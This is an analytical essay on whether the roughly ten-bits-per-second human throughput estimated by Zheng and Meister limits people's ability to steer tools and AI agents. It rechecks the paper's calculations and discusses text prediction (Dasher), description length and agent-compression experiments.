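# Whether the conscious bit rate is the right measure of human capacity to steer tools

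## What a bit measures and what the dispute is about

The conscious bit rate is an estimate of how much information a person's deliberate behaviour carries each second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, put it at about ten bits, whatever the task. They asked why a brain with billions of neurons produces behaviour so slowly. Others have concluded from the same number that nobody can direct a tool, including an AI system, faster than ten bits a second. Whether that follows depends on what a bit measures.

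### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Zheng and Meister open with the game of Twenty Questions. One player thinks of a thing, and the other tries to identify it with questions that take yes or no for an answer. A well-chosen question splits the remaining candidates in half, so one answer cuts a million candidates to 500,000, the next cuts those to 250,000, and twenty answers are enough to find one thing among 2^20, or 1,048,576. If the guesser wins routinely, they infer, the thinker can call up about a million different things in the few seconds allowed. That makes twenty bits in a few seconds, or ten bits a second at most. (Strictly, the guesser's success only sets an upper bound. Players probably think of elephants far more often than of doorstops, and the true figure is then below twenty.)

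A bit is the information someone gains on learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and n bits single out one of 2^n equally likely possibilities. A person who picks one of about a thousand equally likely options every second is therefore working at ten bits a second. In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview in The Transmitter, Meister gives the example of a typist who could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

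Most real possibilities are not equally likely. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, defined the information in an event of probability p as −log₂ p, so less probable events carry more bits. *Interactive Inference* (2025) applies this definition to people using computers. Suppose the guesser first asks "Is it the Eiffel Tower?" when a million things are equally likely. A yes would carry about twenty bits, but it would come in only one game in a million on average. A no would carry less than two millionths of a bit.

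Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen. For a person's next action A, it is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 2 bits. Now take a clerk who approves 99 forms in every 100. An approval carries 0.014 bits and a refusal 6.6, and the average comes to 0.08 bits a form. A predictable action carries few bits because an onlooker who could have guessed it learns little from seeing it. Written English shows the same effect on a larger scale. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but a reader can guess much of what comes next (after a q, almost always a u), and *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives 1.0 to 1.5 bits a letter for real text.

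The formula depends only on probabilities, so each decision the clerk makes carries 0.08 bits whether the forms request stationery or the demolition of houses.

Entropy alone overstates what a person does, because some of the variation in behaviour is noise. Zheng and Meister ask how finely one should measure a person scratching a toe. The movement has far more possible versions in microns than in centimetres, so its entropy grows with the precision of the measurement. A bit rate therefore has to be defined for a person doing a particular task, because the task determines which differences matter. For a typist, it matters which key they press, but not whether the stroke took 91 or 92 milliseconds. For a pianist, small differences in timing and force do matter, so the same person might well have a higher bit rate at a piano than when typing.

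The quantity that leaves out the noise is mutual information,

I = H(A) − H(A|C).

Here C is the context, which Zheng and Meister take to be the task and everything the person has done up to now, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty an observer who knows C still has about the next action. For example, a worker sorts labelled parcels into four chutes, and a quarter of the parcels belong in each, so H(A) is 2 bits. If she never makes a mistake, anyone who reads the labels can predict every drop, so H(A|C) is zero and I is the full 2 bits per parcel. If she picks the right chute 85% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time, H(A|C) is 0.85 bits and I falls to 1.15. If she ignores the labels and drops parcels at random, H(A) is still 2 bits, but H(A|C) is also 2 bits, so I is zero.

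Throughput is the number of task-relevant bits a person's actions settle per second. Shannon showed that any channel has a maximum rate, called its capacity, and *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* recounts how psychologists later applied the idea to human perception. A timed test measures the rate a person reached on that task. To claim that this rate is the person's capacity, one also needs evidence that they were going as fast as they could and that other tasks would not have let them go faster.

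Steering here means making a tool's results differ in the ways a person wants them to differ. It is harder to score than copying because the person gives instructions and does not merely follow them. An experimenter can check the worker's labels, which are printed on the parcels, but cannot read what someone directing a tool wants.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Sensory input is by far the largest, at about 10^9 bits a second according to Zheng and Meister. The figure depends heavily on where it is measured. They estimate 1.6 gigabits a second for the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye, and 100 megabits or less for the optic nerve that leaves it. *The restless brain* puts the rate at 10^10 bits a second at the retina and only 10^4 at the input layer of the visual cortex, which is still a thousand times 10 bits a second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language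 Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, collect estimates of this kind and consider them accurate to about an order of magnitude.

People are aware of much less, and how much is far harder to measure. Xie and Alanwar cite a maximum of about 40 bits a second, from a table dating to the 1980s, and *The restless brain* gives 100 or less. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second from how accurately people responded as the uncertainty of a stimulus and the time they saw it varied. That figure is for cognitive control, the processes that select what reaches the conscious mind, and not for awareness itself. People commonly feel that they take in far more. Zheng and Meister call this feeling an illusion, and point out that a scene seems sharp everywhere although the eye resolves fine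 detail only within a few degrees of the centre of gaze. I doubt that timed tests can settle the matter, because an experimenter can learn what someone noticed only from what that person then says or does.

The ten-bit figure measures throughput, the amount that a person's actions settle. The phrase "conscious bit rate" blurs this a little, though it fits insofar as the tasks were deliberate. Meister adds the caveat, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* in Neith, that the activities involved mostly conscious processing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected, in a newspaper report by Zimmer (2024), that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, he found their argument "pretty airtight". His objection has some force for tools that people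 handle with practised movements, such as a bicycle, and less for tools that they instruct in words.

The effects of those actions need not be measurable in bits. A railway signaller settles one bit by choosing tea over coffee, and one bit by throwing a switch that sends a thousand tonnes of freight to one port instead of another.

Neuroscientists are interested in the paradox that the senses take in a hundred million times more information than a person's actions specify. That paradox has little to do with tools, where the question is how the information specified by a person's actions relates to what those actions achieve.

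### Why a limit on directing tools would matter

People have gained most of their power over the world through tools, while their brains have stayed much the same from one generation to the next. Any limit on how much a person can get a tool to do as she wishes would also limit how much power people can gain this way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was early to connect the ten-bit paper to AI. When he presented it in his newsletter, he asked in the heading what human slowness tells us about AI risk (Clark, 2024).

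Agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input between them, have since made the concern more practical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often cannot keep up when they watch agents in real time. According to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), users compress what they want into a brief prompt, and the gap between what they meant and how the agent interprets it widens as tasks grow more complex. The software engineer Addy Osmani writes in *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026) that one person can start any number of coding agents, but all the judgment needed to steer them still has to come from that person, who can only deal with things one at a time.

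None of this evidence is measured in bits per second. People might fall behind their agents because they read slowly, because they do not know what they want, or because the software shows them the wrong things. Only slow reading looks much like a throughput limit.

### Three views and a test

The ceiling view is that a throughput of about ten bits a second limits how much a person can steer. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, talks this way. Fortune (2024) reports him saying that an AI running at terabits a second would find people who communicate at a few bits a second like a tree. In an interview remark that the website muskwiki reprints, he says that a dramatically higher output rate would help align AI with what people collectively want.

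The rich-options reply is that a few bits can select a large, detailed result when the tool supplies the detail. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) makes this point about conversation, where a short sentence can call up a large body of knowledge because both speakers already share it. Zheng and Meister themselves come close to this reply when they suggest that a paralysed patient could move a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words if the robot predicts likely requests.

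The judgment reply is that the quality of a person's choices limits steering, not the number they make per second. People in AI often call this scarce judgment about what is worth doing "taste". Adomaitis applies the idea to agents, saying that human attention should go to significance, risk and direction rather than to approving every small step.

Whether anyone could raise the ceiling is a separate question. Musk hopes to raise it with implants. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk would still communicate at about ten bits a second and might as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador says in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can overcome the limit. One can agree with Zador about the speed of thought and still reject the ceiling view, which concerns what people can do with that speed.

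All three views can also accept that ten yes-or-no decisions can lead to at most 1,024 different results, however powerful the tool, because those decisions are its only information from the person about which result she wants now. Whether 1,024 is a small number depends on what the results are and how well she picks among them.

Throughput is the right measure of steering only if two conditions hold. Settling more bits per second must give a person more control over the results, and people who settle the same number must have the same amount of control. Engine speed, as a measure of how fast a car is moving, meets only the first condition. In any one gear, the car goes faster as the engine does, but two drivers at 3,000 revolutions per minute can be travelling at very different speeds if one is in second gear and the other in fifth.

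If the rich-options reply is right, a tool acts like a gear, and the same person at the same rate has more control with one tool than with another. The judgment reply concerns two people with the same tool and the same rate, one of whom chooses better. It also puts the first condition in doubt, because extra bits that go into bad choices don't bring people closer to what they wanted. In Neith's article, the behavioural economist Colin Camerer proposes research that bears on this. He recommends studying complicated tasks at which some people become extraordinary, to find out which other processes produce such performances under a ten-bit constraint.

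Throughput could fail the second condition and still limit what people can do. Similarly, an engine that cannot exceed 6,000 revolutions per minute limits the car's speed in every gear, but the top speed differs from gear to gear.

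## Typists, card memorisers and gamers: how the figure of ten bits was obtained

Zheng and Meister derived the figure of ten bits a second from existing data rather than a new experiment. They collected laboratory measurements going back to the 1950s and world records from puzzles, memory contests and video games, then estimated for each how many different things a person could have done in the time. Most of the calculations fit on one line and are easy to check. A few don't give the printed result, and several assume a number of bits per action.

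### The typist

An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters to a word that makes ten keystrokes a second, and Zheng and Meister multiply by the information in each character:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The figure of one bit per character comes from Shannon's 1951 study of printed English, and the typist's estimated rate depends heavily on it. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the same typist would produce 47 bits a second. If English carries 1.5 bits a letter, the typist produces 15. The rate therefore depends on how well someone can predict the text, which matters a great deal once software does the predicting.

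Counting one bit per keystroke is reasonable, even though a typist has to hit the right key out of dozens each time, because typists slow down drastically when they have to copy random characters. If they could handle 47 bits a second, they would copy random letters about as fast as prose.

The same method gives 13 bits a second for speech, based on a guideline that recommends narrating instructional material at 160 words a minute. Listeners can follow that pace comfortably, so it may not be the fastest that they or the narrator could manage.

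### Cubes, cards and binary digits

The speed of people's fingers and tongues may be what limits their bit rate. To check, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or 2^65, so anyone who can solve it blindfolded has taken in 65 bits. (The preprint has 10^16, a misprint that doesn't affect the result.) In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube, which gives a rate of 11.8 bits a second.

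Competitors tend to spend about as long looking as solving. If movement were the serious constraint, solving should take much longer than looking, so the authors conclude that people perceive about as fast as they act.

However, the cuber also has to remember what he saw, so memory might limit his speed. Memory contests require people to hold information for longer. In "5 Minute Binary", contestants study pages of ones and zeros for five minutes and then have fifteen minutes to write them down. The record holder got 1,467 digits right, or 4.9 bits for each second of study. In "Speed Cards", they memorise the order of a shuffled deck and start recalling it five minutes after they first see it. A deck has 52! possible orders, about 2^226, and the 2018 record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits a second. Zheng and Meister conclude that people take in information at the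 same rate, within a factor of two of ten bits a second, whether they must hold it for ten seconds or for 300.

"The same rate" is a generous description, since the card record is more than three and a half times the binary one, perhaps because the card event is a sprint and the binary event lasts five minutes.

All three figures also leave out the time spent acting. Over the whole 12.78 seconds, the cuber's rate is 5.1 bits a second. If the binary champion used all fifteen minutes of writing time, his rate over the whole contest was 1.2 bits a second. Counting only the time before the blindfold goes on makes sense for studying perception. But someone directing a tool has to read what it shows and then respond, so the total time is often the relevant one for them.

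### The rest of the table

Zheng and Meister list twelve activities, here in rough order of rate:

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in five minutes |
| Choice reactions | about 5 | Extra time needed as the number of options grows |
| Tetris, top-ranked players | about 7 | Possible placements and pieces per second |
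| StarCraft, professional | 10 | Actions per minute at an assumed 1 bit each |
| Typing English | 10 | Characters per second at 1 bit each |
| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 | Speed and precision of aimed movements |
| Inspecting a cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | about 13 | Recommended narration speed |
| Memorising cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Letters per glance at 1 bit each |
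| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Information per syllable and syllables per second |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | Drawings named after half a second |

The highest rate is about ten times the lowest. Some of the difference probably comes from the people and tasks, and some from how the researchers calculated the rates.

The choice-reaction figure has the best experimental support. The psychologist W. E. Hick (1952) had people respond to between two and ten lamps that flashed in random order, with a different movement for each lamp. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman (1953) repeated the experiment in units of bits and found a straight line, which one can write as

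T = a + H/r.

T is the reaction time, H is the number of bits in the choice, a is the time a response takes when there is no choice, and r is about 5 bits a second. At that rate, each doubling of the number of lamps adds a fifth of a second. If a were 0.2 seconds, someone choosing among eight lamps would take 0.8 seconds to settle 3 bits, so the rate over the whole reaction would be below 4 bits a second. Other experiments of this type gave rates from a few bits a second to ten.

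Paul Fitts (1954) had people move their forearms rapidly back and forth between small target areas, in four versions of the task. The bits measure the precision of the movement. A narrower target rules out more of the places where the hand could have landed, so halving its width adds one bit. In bursts of about 20 seconds, well-practised people reached 10 to 12 bits a second in all four versions.

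The video-game figures are much weaker. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister assume up to 36 equally likely placements for a piece (four orientations times nine positions) and three to four pieces a second. Choosing one of 36 placements takes 5.2 bits, so their assumptions give 15 to 21 bits a second, not the 7 they report. The true figure could still be close to 7, because good players consider most placements absurd and some pieces have fewer orientations, but the calculation doesn't show that.

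For StarCraft, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time, the table gives 10 bits a second and the appendix gives 16.7. The higher figure assumes a peak of 1,000 actions a minute and one bit per action, by analogy with English letters. Zheng and Meister call this generous, because players use a few keys over and over and many presses repeat the same order. That is a reasonable guess about redundancy, but StarCraft does not independently confirm the typist's figure, because the one bit per action was taken from the typist calculation.

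The speech figure at the top of the table comes from Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019), who multiplied the information in a syllable by the number of syllables a second. They found similar rates across 17 languages, about 39 bits a second, because speakers of faster languages convey less information in each syllable. The method used for the typist gave 13 bits a second for narrated English. Narrators probably speak more slowly than ordinary speakers, but the main reason for the lower figure is likely to be that Coupé's method leaves in much of the redundancy of language, as Zheng and Meister point out. A listener who uses the whole conversation to predict what comes next gains less information from each syllable than the 39-bit figure implies.

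The estimate of 28 to 45 bits a second for reading also comes down. It assumes that a reader takes in seven to nine new letters in each glance of 200 to 250 milliseconds, which would be 340 to 540 words a minute. Xie and Alanwar cite a measured speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which gives about 20 bits a second at five letters a word and one bit a letter.

For object recognition, Zheng and Meister use a 1956 experiment in which Sziklai showed people 16 line drawings at once for half a second. All 50 participants could name at least one, most named two, and one named three. Sziklai treated each name as a choice from about a thousand picturable nouns, which is 10 bits. Zheng and Meister write 20 bits a name, but their result of 40 bits a second matches two names at 10 bits each in half a second. That rate counts only the time the drawings were visible, and people may well have kept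 working out what they had seen after that. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone could name four objects a second for a minute.

This correction brings the high values closer to the rest, though not all the way to ten. Zheng and Meister say that many of their numbers are rough, and that those calculated only from averages and variances are probably accurate to within a factor of two.

For their own purposes this hardly matters. They want to explain what they call the sifting number, the ratio of what the senses take in to what behaviour puts out:

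10^9 bits/s ÷ 10 bits/s = 10^8.

The numerator comes mainly from the eye. A cone cell's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts, with noise of about 1 millivolt, and can change about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives each cone a capacity of some 270 bits a second, and 6 million cones together reach the 1.6 gigabits mentioned earlier. That capacity assumes ideal stimulation, and an ordinary scene would use less. Using the optic nerve's 100 megabits instead lowers the ratio to 10^7. With the cone figure rounded to 1 gigabit, replacing 10 with 40 in the denominator still leaves a factor of 25 million to explain.

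The exact figure matters more for the question about tools. A person who can settle 40 bits a second needs a quarter of the time to give the same instructions as a person who can settle 10. If this rate is the ceiling on how much a person can steer, one supervisor at the higher rate could do the work of four at the lower rate.

### Why a rate needs a task

Every example in Zheng and Meister's table has some standard for a correct result, which determines which differences between actions count. They leave out dancing and dreaming, for which they think a rate would be hard even to define.

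An estimate by Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, shows how arbitrary the number becomes without a task. He takes 14 major joint groups, allows each of them only 10 positions and records the posture 10 times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s.

With 100 positions per joint group, the result would be 930 bits a second, and recording 20 times a second would double it again, even though the person's movements were the same. The calculation also treats all postures as equally likely at every instant, but an elbow is nearly where it was a tenth of a second earlier. So 465 bits a second is the data rate of an uncompressed recording of a body, much as 47 bits a second was the uncompressed rate for typing.

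Angle heads Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants with high data rates, so he has a commercial interest in large numbers. But he largely accepts that people decide things at 10 to 50 bits a second, and he offers the posture figure to illustrate his argument that bodies could do far more than people decide to do with them.

### Photographic memory, vivid scenes and unconscious learning

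People often respond to the ten-bit figure with counterexamples, and Zheng and Meister discuss three kinds.

Some people supposedly remember a whole page after a single glance. "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" argues that if such people existed, they would win every memory contest, and the record for memorising binary digits would be higher than 5 bits a second. The artist Stephen Wiltshire draws whole cities after a helicopter flight, but he does not get every building right. Even if he did, the paper calculates, 1,000 buildings in any of 1,000 styles each would amount to 10,000 bits, or 4 bits a second over a 45-minute flight. The number of styles is the paper's assumption. If he correctly drew 30 bits of detail per building, the rate would be 11 bits a second, still far below what a photographic memory would require.

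One scientific report conflicts with the figure of ten bits a second. Stromeyer and Psotka (1970) tested a woman with random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that look meaningless separately but show a shape in depth when each eye sees one of them. She reportedly saw the shape although she had viewed the two patterns on different days. Each pattern had 10,000 dots and she had two minutes to view it, which would mean she memorised more than 80 bits a second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because the brain combines signals from the two eyes at a very early stage of vision, and a remembered pattern would have to re-enter at that stage. They also know of no supporting studies since. A single unreplicated case is weak evidence, and even if it were sound, it would raise the limit about tenfold for one extraordinary person.

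A more common objection is that a glance at a street seems to reveal far more than ten bits of detail. Zhaoping (2025), in *Vision*, attributes this impression to how people move their eyes. They shift their gaze about three times a second but, when asked, report only 10 or 20 shifts a minute. Because they find a clear image wherever they look, they conclude that the whole scene is clear, like someone who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he opens the door. The eye's poor resolution away from the centre of gaze only partly explains why the rest of the scene is unclear. A letter off to one side can be legible alone but illegible when other letters surround it, even when they are far enough from it that they shouldn't fall on the same cone cells, so the eye has picked up the letter and the brain loses it later.

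Zheng and Meister also suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the room. This test is less convincing, because a guest who describes the room badly may have seen it well but forgotten it.

The third objection is that the brain may store a great deal without anyone noticing. Zheng and Meister reply with experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. If a kitten's brain fully learned that edges now lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, it would acquire log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, over weeks. The same statistics hold everywhere in the visual field, so the brain doesn't need to learn them separately for each spot.

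This reply works for the slow tuning of the visual system, but it doesn't address another kind of unconscious processing, which keeps a person from falling over.

### The objection from movement

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski made that objection in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, a Comment in Nature Neuroscience (2025). In Xie and Alanwar's summary, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei had already made much the same distinction when Zimmer interviewed him.

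A hiker who crosses a stream on loose stones instead of using the bridge has made a one-bit choice. But every time a stone tips, her legs and back correct for it, and someone who knew exactly how the stone had moved could largely predict the corrections. If the task is to stay upright, the formula for mutual information therefore counts them as signal rather than noise. Zheng and Meister's definition of throughput allows such corrections to be counted, but they chose tasks that leave them out.

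Fitts's experiments involved movement and still gave only 10 to 12 bits a second, but they scored where the arm ended up, not the many adjustments that muscles made on the way. Angle illustrates the same gap with an imaginary carnival game in which a screen shows a cat or a dog, and the player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat and the right hoop for a dog. The choice of hoop is one bit per picture, but getting the ball in takes continuous feedback from eyes, joints and skin.

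It is unclear how many bits a second the corrections amount to. Angle's figure of 465 can't settle this, because he counted the postures a body could take, not the ones that depend on a tipping stone.

Some evidence suggests that the rate varies even within a single kind of movement task. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, point out that researchers inferred a fixed rate from simple choices such as Hick's lamps. They studied people tracking a moving target, and split the information shared by target and hand into a predictable part, which needs almost no real-time processing, and a part that corrects errors. The second part, their stand-in for the brain's processing rate, rose with the difficulty of the task. They relate this to theories that people exert mental effort only when it is worthwhile. If that is right, a low rate on an easy task is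 a poor measure of capacity, and the more trustworthy entries in Zheng and Meister's table are those in which people were clearly working hard, such as the records.

### Has anyone measured a conscious rate?

Every experiment in the table recorded what people did, whether they pressed keys, wrote down digits, moved their arms or named drawings. None measured how much the participants were aware of, and neither did Wu and colleagues in their estimate of cognitive control. Zheng and Meister's only example of thought without movement is the game of Twenty Questions, which they time only as "a few seconds".

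The older figure of about 40 bits a second is meant to describe consciousness itself. The Danish writer Tor Nørretranders popularised it in *The User Illusion*, taking it from the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann's 1980s table, mentioned earlier. The table lists it alongside rates for the senses of 10^7 bits a second for vision, 10^6 for touch, 10^5 each for hearing and smell, and 10^3 for taste. Xie and Alanwar find that nobody has produced a modern total for touch to replace Zimmermann's.

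Zhaoping traces a figure of 40 further back, to observations in the 1950s that people can recognise only about 40 bits of visual information a second. Sziklai's drawings date from those years and give the same number, so this may be the same finding. If so, the figure also measures behaviour, namely what people could name after half-second glimpses.

The figures of 10 and 40 bits per second are both estimates of what people can report or do, made with different tasks and different assumptions about what was predictable, so it would be wrong to treat them as rival measurements of consciousness.

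The ceiling view does not require a conscious rate, because a tool receives only what a person types, says or does. The relevant quantity is the rate of deliberate action, whatever the person experiences at the time.

### One decision at a time

People seem to make deliberate choices one at a time, although their senses process thousands of things at once. Zheng and Meister think this largely explains the low rate. Their main evidence is the psychological refractory period, a delay when a person has to respond to two things in quick succession.

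In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. Shortly afterwards she sees a letter and presses the matching key. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer she takes to press the key, even though the two tasks use different senses and muscles. Psychologists usually explain this by dividing each task into perceiving, choosing and moving, and supposing that the second choice can't begin until the first is finished, while the other stages can overlap.

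Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 200 and moving 100, so that either task alone takes 400. The letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. She has perceived it by 150 milliseconds, but she is still choosing her answer to the tone until 300. Only then can she start choosing the key, which she presses at 600. That is 550 milliseconds after the letter appeared, 150 longer than normal. If the letter had come 200 milliseconds after the tone, there would have been no delay. Below 200, each millisecond cut from the gap adds a millisecond to the second response time. A queue produces this pattern, which a general shortage of attention would not obviously do.

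*Artificial Stupidity* (2020) lists the refractory period as one of three bottlenecks. The others are the attentional blink, which limits what people can consciously perceive, and visual short-term memory, which limits what they can hold in mind. Zheng and Meister add the example of a noisy party, where the ear processes many frequencies in parallel but a guest can follow only one conversation. The brain settles on one speaker before it divides the sound into words. Angle suggests trying to write a different sentence with each hand while speaking, which the body has all the muscles to do.

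No one knows why people make choices one at a time. Zheng and Meister mention a simulated circuit that makes simple decisions with 2,000 neurons. Hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex, so a shortage of neurons can't be the reason. They speculate that brains first evolved to steer an animal through water, and an animal can only move in one direction at a time.

Making choices one at a time does not by itself limit a person to ten bits a second. Someone who makes five choices a second, each among four options, processes 10 bits a second. If she could choose among a thousand options just as quickly, she would process about 50 while still making one choice at a time. Hick's and Hyman's results suggest that she can't, because larger choices take longer. The limit on throughput therefore depends both on people making one choice at a time and on each choice taking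 longer the more bits it involves.

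## Writing with a text predictor: how a few bits select a large result

According to the rich-options reply, people supply only about ten bits a second, but those bits can still produce large results. Writing is a good test case because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next letter, which makes it possible to count the bits the writer still has to supply.

### Dasher

David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, thought keyboards were wasteful because they require a keystroke for every letter, even letters that are easy to guess. In 1997 he had the idea for Dasher, a program for writing by pointing, and his colleague David Ward turned the prototype into usable software.

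Ward and MacKay (2002), in *Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction*, explain this way of writing with an imaginary library that holds every possible book in alphabetical order on one shelf. Writing a text means finding the book that contains it. Someone who wants to write "hello" points at the h section, and the display zooms in until she can see the sections for ha, hb, hc and so on. She steers into he, then into hel. If she goes wrong, she points to the left and the display zooms out.

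Dasher gives each letter space in proportion to its probability given the preceding letters, which makes spelling less laborious than if every letter had equal space. After an h, the vowels and y get most of the space, and common words such as "had" and "have" are already visible. The probabilities come from a simple language model that counts how often each letter followed similar strings in a sample text.

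Suppose the model gives t 20% of the shelf, gives h half of the t section, and gives e 60% of the th section. Then "the" occupies 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 of the shelf, and to select it the user supplies only the −log₂ 0.06, or 4.1 bits, that the model's predictions leave unsettled. If all 26 letters had equal shares at each step, "the" would occupy one part in 17,576, and selecting it would take 14.1 bits.

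Dasher runs arithmetic coding, a method of compressing text, in reverse. A compression program finds the range of numbers assigned to a text and stores the shortest binary number that identifies that range. Predictable texts have wider ranges, so they get shorter numbers. In Dasher, the user's gestures supply the number and the program turns it into text. Kaifosh (2010), in *User interfaces and data entry with real time inverse arithmetic coding*, points out that users can select likely entries quickly because selecting them takes little information.

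After an hour's practice, people writing with their eyes reached up to 25 words a minute with Dasher, compared with 15 on an on-screen keyboard, where they also made about five times as many errors. Only four people used Dasher in this test, and two used the keyboard. The test also favoured Dasher, because the participants took dictation from Jane Austen's *Emma* and Ward and MacKay had trained the model on other passages of the same novel. With a mouse, Ward reached 39 words a minute. *Modelling Noise-Resilient Single-Switch Scanning Systems* (2017) reports that an expert using a single button wrote 10 words a minute with only 0.4 presses per character. Dasher's model typically compresses English to about 2 bits a character, so each press conveyed about 5 bits, which is possible with one button because the user chooses when to press it.

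MacKay had hoped for much faster writing. In *Press Information*, MacKay (2002) recalls estimating that one finger can generate about 24 bits a second. With a model that needed only 1 bit a character, that would give 24 characters a second, or nearly 290 words a minute. Ward's 39 words a minute is 3.25 characters a second, or 6.5 bits a second at 2 bits a character. A better model could at most have doubled his speed. Most of the shortfall arose because he generated bits at only about a quarter of the rate MacKay had hoped for, so Dasher gives no reason to think that people can exceed ten bits a second by pointing.

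These speeds are more than twenty years old, but researchers still use Dasher as a benchmark. *Predictive Tree-based Virtual Keyboard for Improved Gaze Typing* (2024) compares it with a newer keyboard for eye-trackers. Most people now encounter text prediction in assistants that draft whole sentences or paragraphs. Someone who asks for a draft will usually accept many different versions, whereas a Dasher user taking dictation must reproduce one exact text.

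### Five thousand bits or thirty

A parent wants a 1,000-word petition about a broken swing, which is 5,000 characters at five characters a word. If all letters were equally likely, she would have to supply 23,500 bits, which takes 39 minutes at ten bits a second. With a predictor that reduces this to 1 bit per character, she would supply 5,000 bits in about 8 minutes. She could also type "Ask council to mend the swings" and let a language model write the petition. At the same 1 bit per character, that 30-character brief requires about 30 bits and takes 3 seconds.

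Prediction cuts the time she needs to write a petition from 39 minutes to a little over 8. She can cut it to 3 seconds only if she doesn't mind exactly which petition she gets.

Description length, the number of bits she must supply for a given tool to produce an acceptable result, captures both savings:

L = −log₂ P(S).

S is the set of results she would accept, and P(S) is the total probability that the tool assigns to them. If only one text will do and its probability is 2^−5000, L is 5,000 bits. If she would accept any of 2^4970 texts that are each about that likely, their probabilities add up to 2^−30 and L is 30 bits. The finished petition is equally specific in both cases, but in the second the tool settled 4,970 of the 5,000 bits.

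The formula gives the number of bits needed under an ideal code. A brief in English works only if the tool interprets the words roughly as she meant them. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes up a few bytes, while a photograph of one takes a few hundred thousand, because the listener already knows what a car looks like. Pairs of people who repeatedly describe the same abstract figure to each other may start with a whole sentence about someone's arms and end up calling it "the ice skater". However, codebooks differ between people. Research that Xie and Alanwar cite found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared theirs. A parent and a council may well differ as much over what "mend" means.

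The three-second figure also leaves out reading time. At 238 words a minute, she needs over four minutes to read the petition once. If the tool offers eight drafts, she can pick one with 3 bits, but reading them all takes over half an hour. Scientific American mentions that many people find it slower to assess and rewrite suggested text than to write from scratch. For someone who checks the text, the tool therefore reduces the bits she supplies much more than the time she spends.

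### Retrieval, feedback and stricter standards

A tool can shorten descriptions in ways other than predicting text. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) measured how much several components of AI agents do this. In their set-up, a sender has the target, a receiver has the tool, and both know the task. The sender transmits just enough bits for the tool to produce an acceptable result, and Qin and Zhang record how the number of bits changes when they add a component.

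One component was retrieval, which looks up documents and gives them to the model. Qin and Zhang took 100 questions that require facts from two passages and measured how many bits a small language model needed to arrive at the exact answer. Without documents, it needed 24.46 bits on average, equivalent to a one in 23 million chance of giving the right answer. With the two relevant passages, it needed 6.17 bits, or a one in 72 chance. When they mixed those passages with eight irrelevant ones, it needed 7.34 bits. With only two irrelevant passages, it needed 21.52 bits on average, but on 24 of the 100 questions it needed more bits than it did without documents.

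In another experiment, the target was a protein, and the receiver could produce any sequence that had a suitable length, contained certain short patterns typical of the protein's family, and was classified as a member of that family by a standard search program. The tool could try 32 candidates per protein. Without feedback, it found an acceptable one for 68 of 100 proteins. When Qin and Zhang gave the tool feedback on which patterns a failed candidate lacked and let it repair them, it succeeded for 98, and the average number of bits needed fell from 402.99 to 27.58.

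Few proteins needed anywhere near 375 fewer bits. Pointing to one of 32 candidates takes 5 bits. When none of them passes, the sender has to spell out the original sequence, which the averages imply takes over 1,000 bits. So feedback saved more than 1,000 bits on about 30 proteins and almost nothing on the others. The 5 bits also leave out the work of checking the candidates, which a program did. A biologist would probably need a long time to judge 32 candidates herself.

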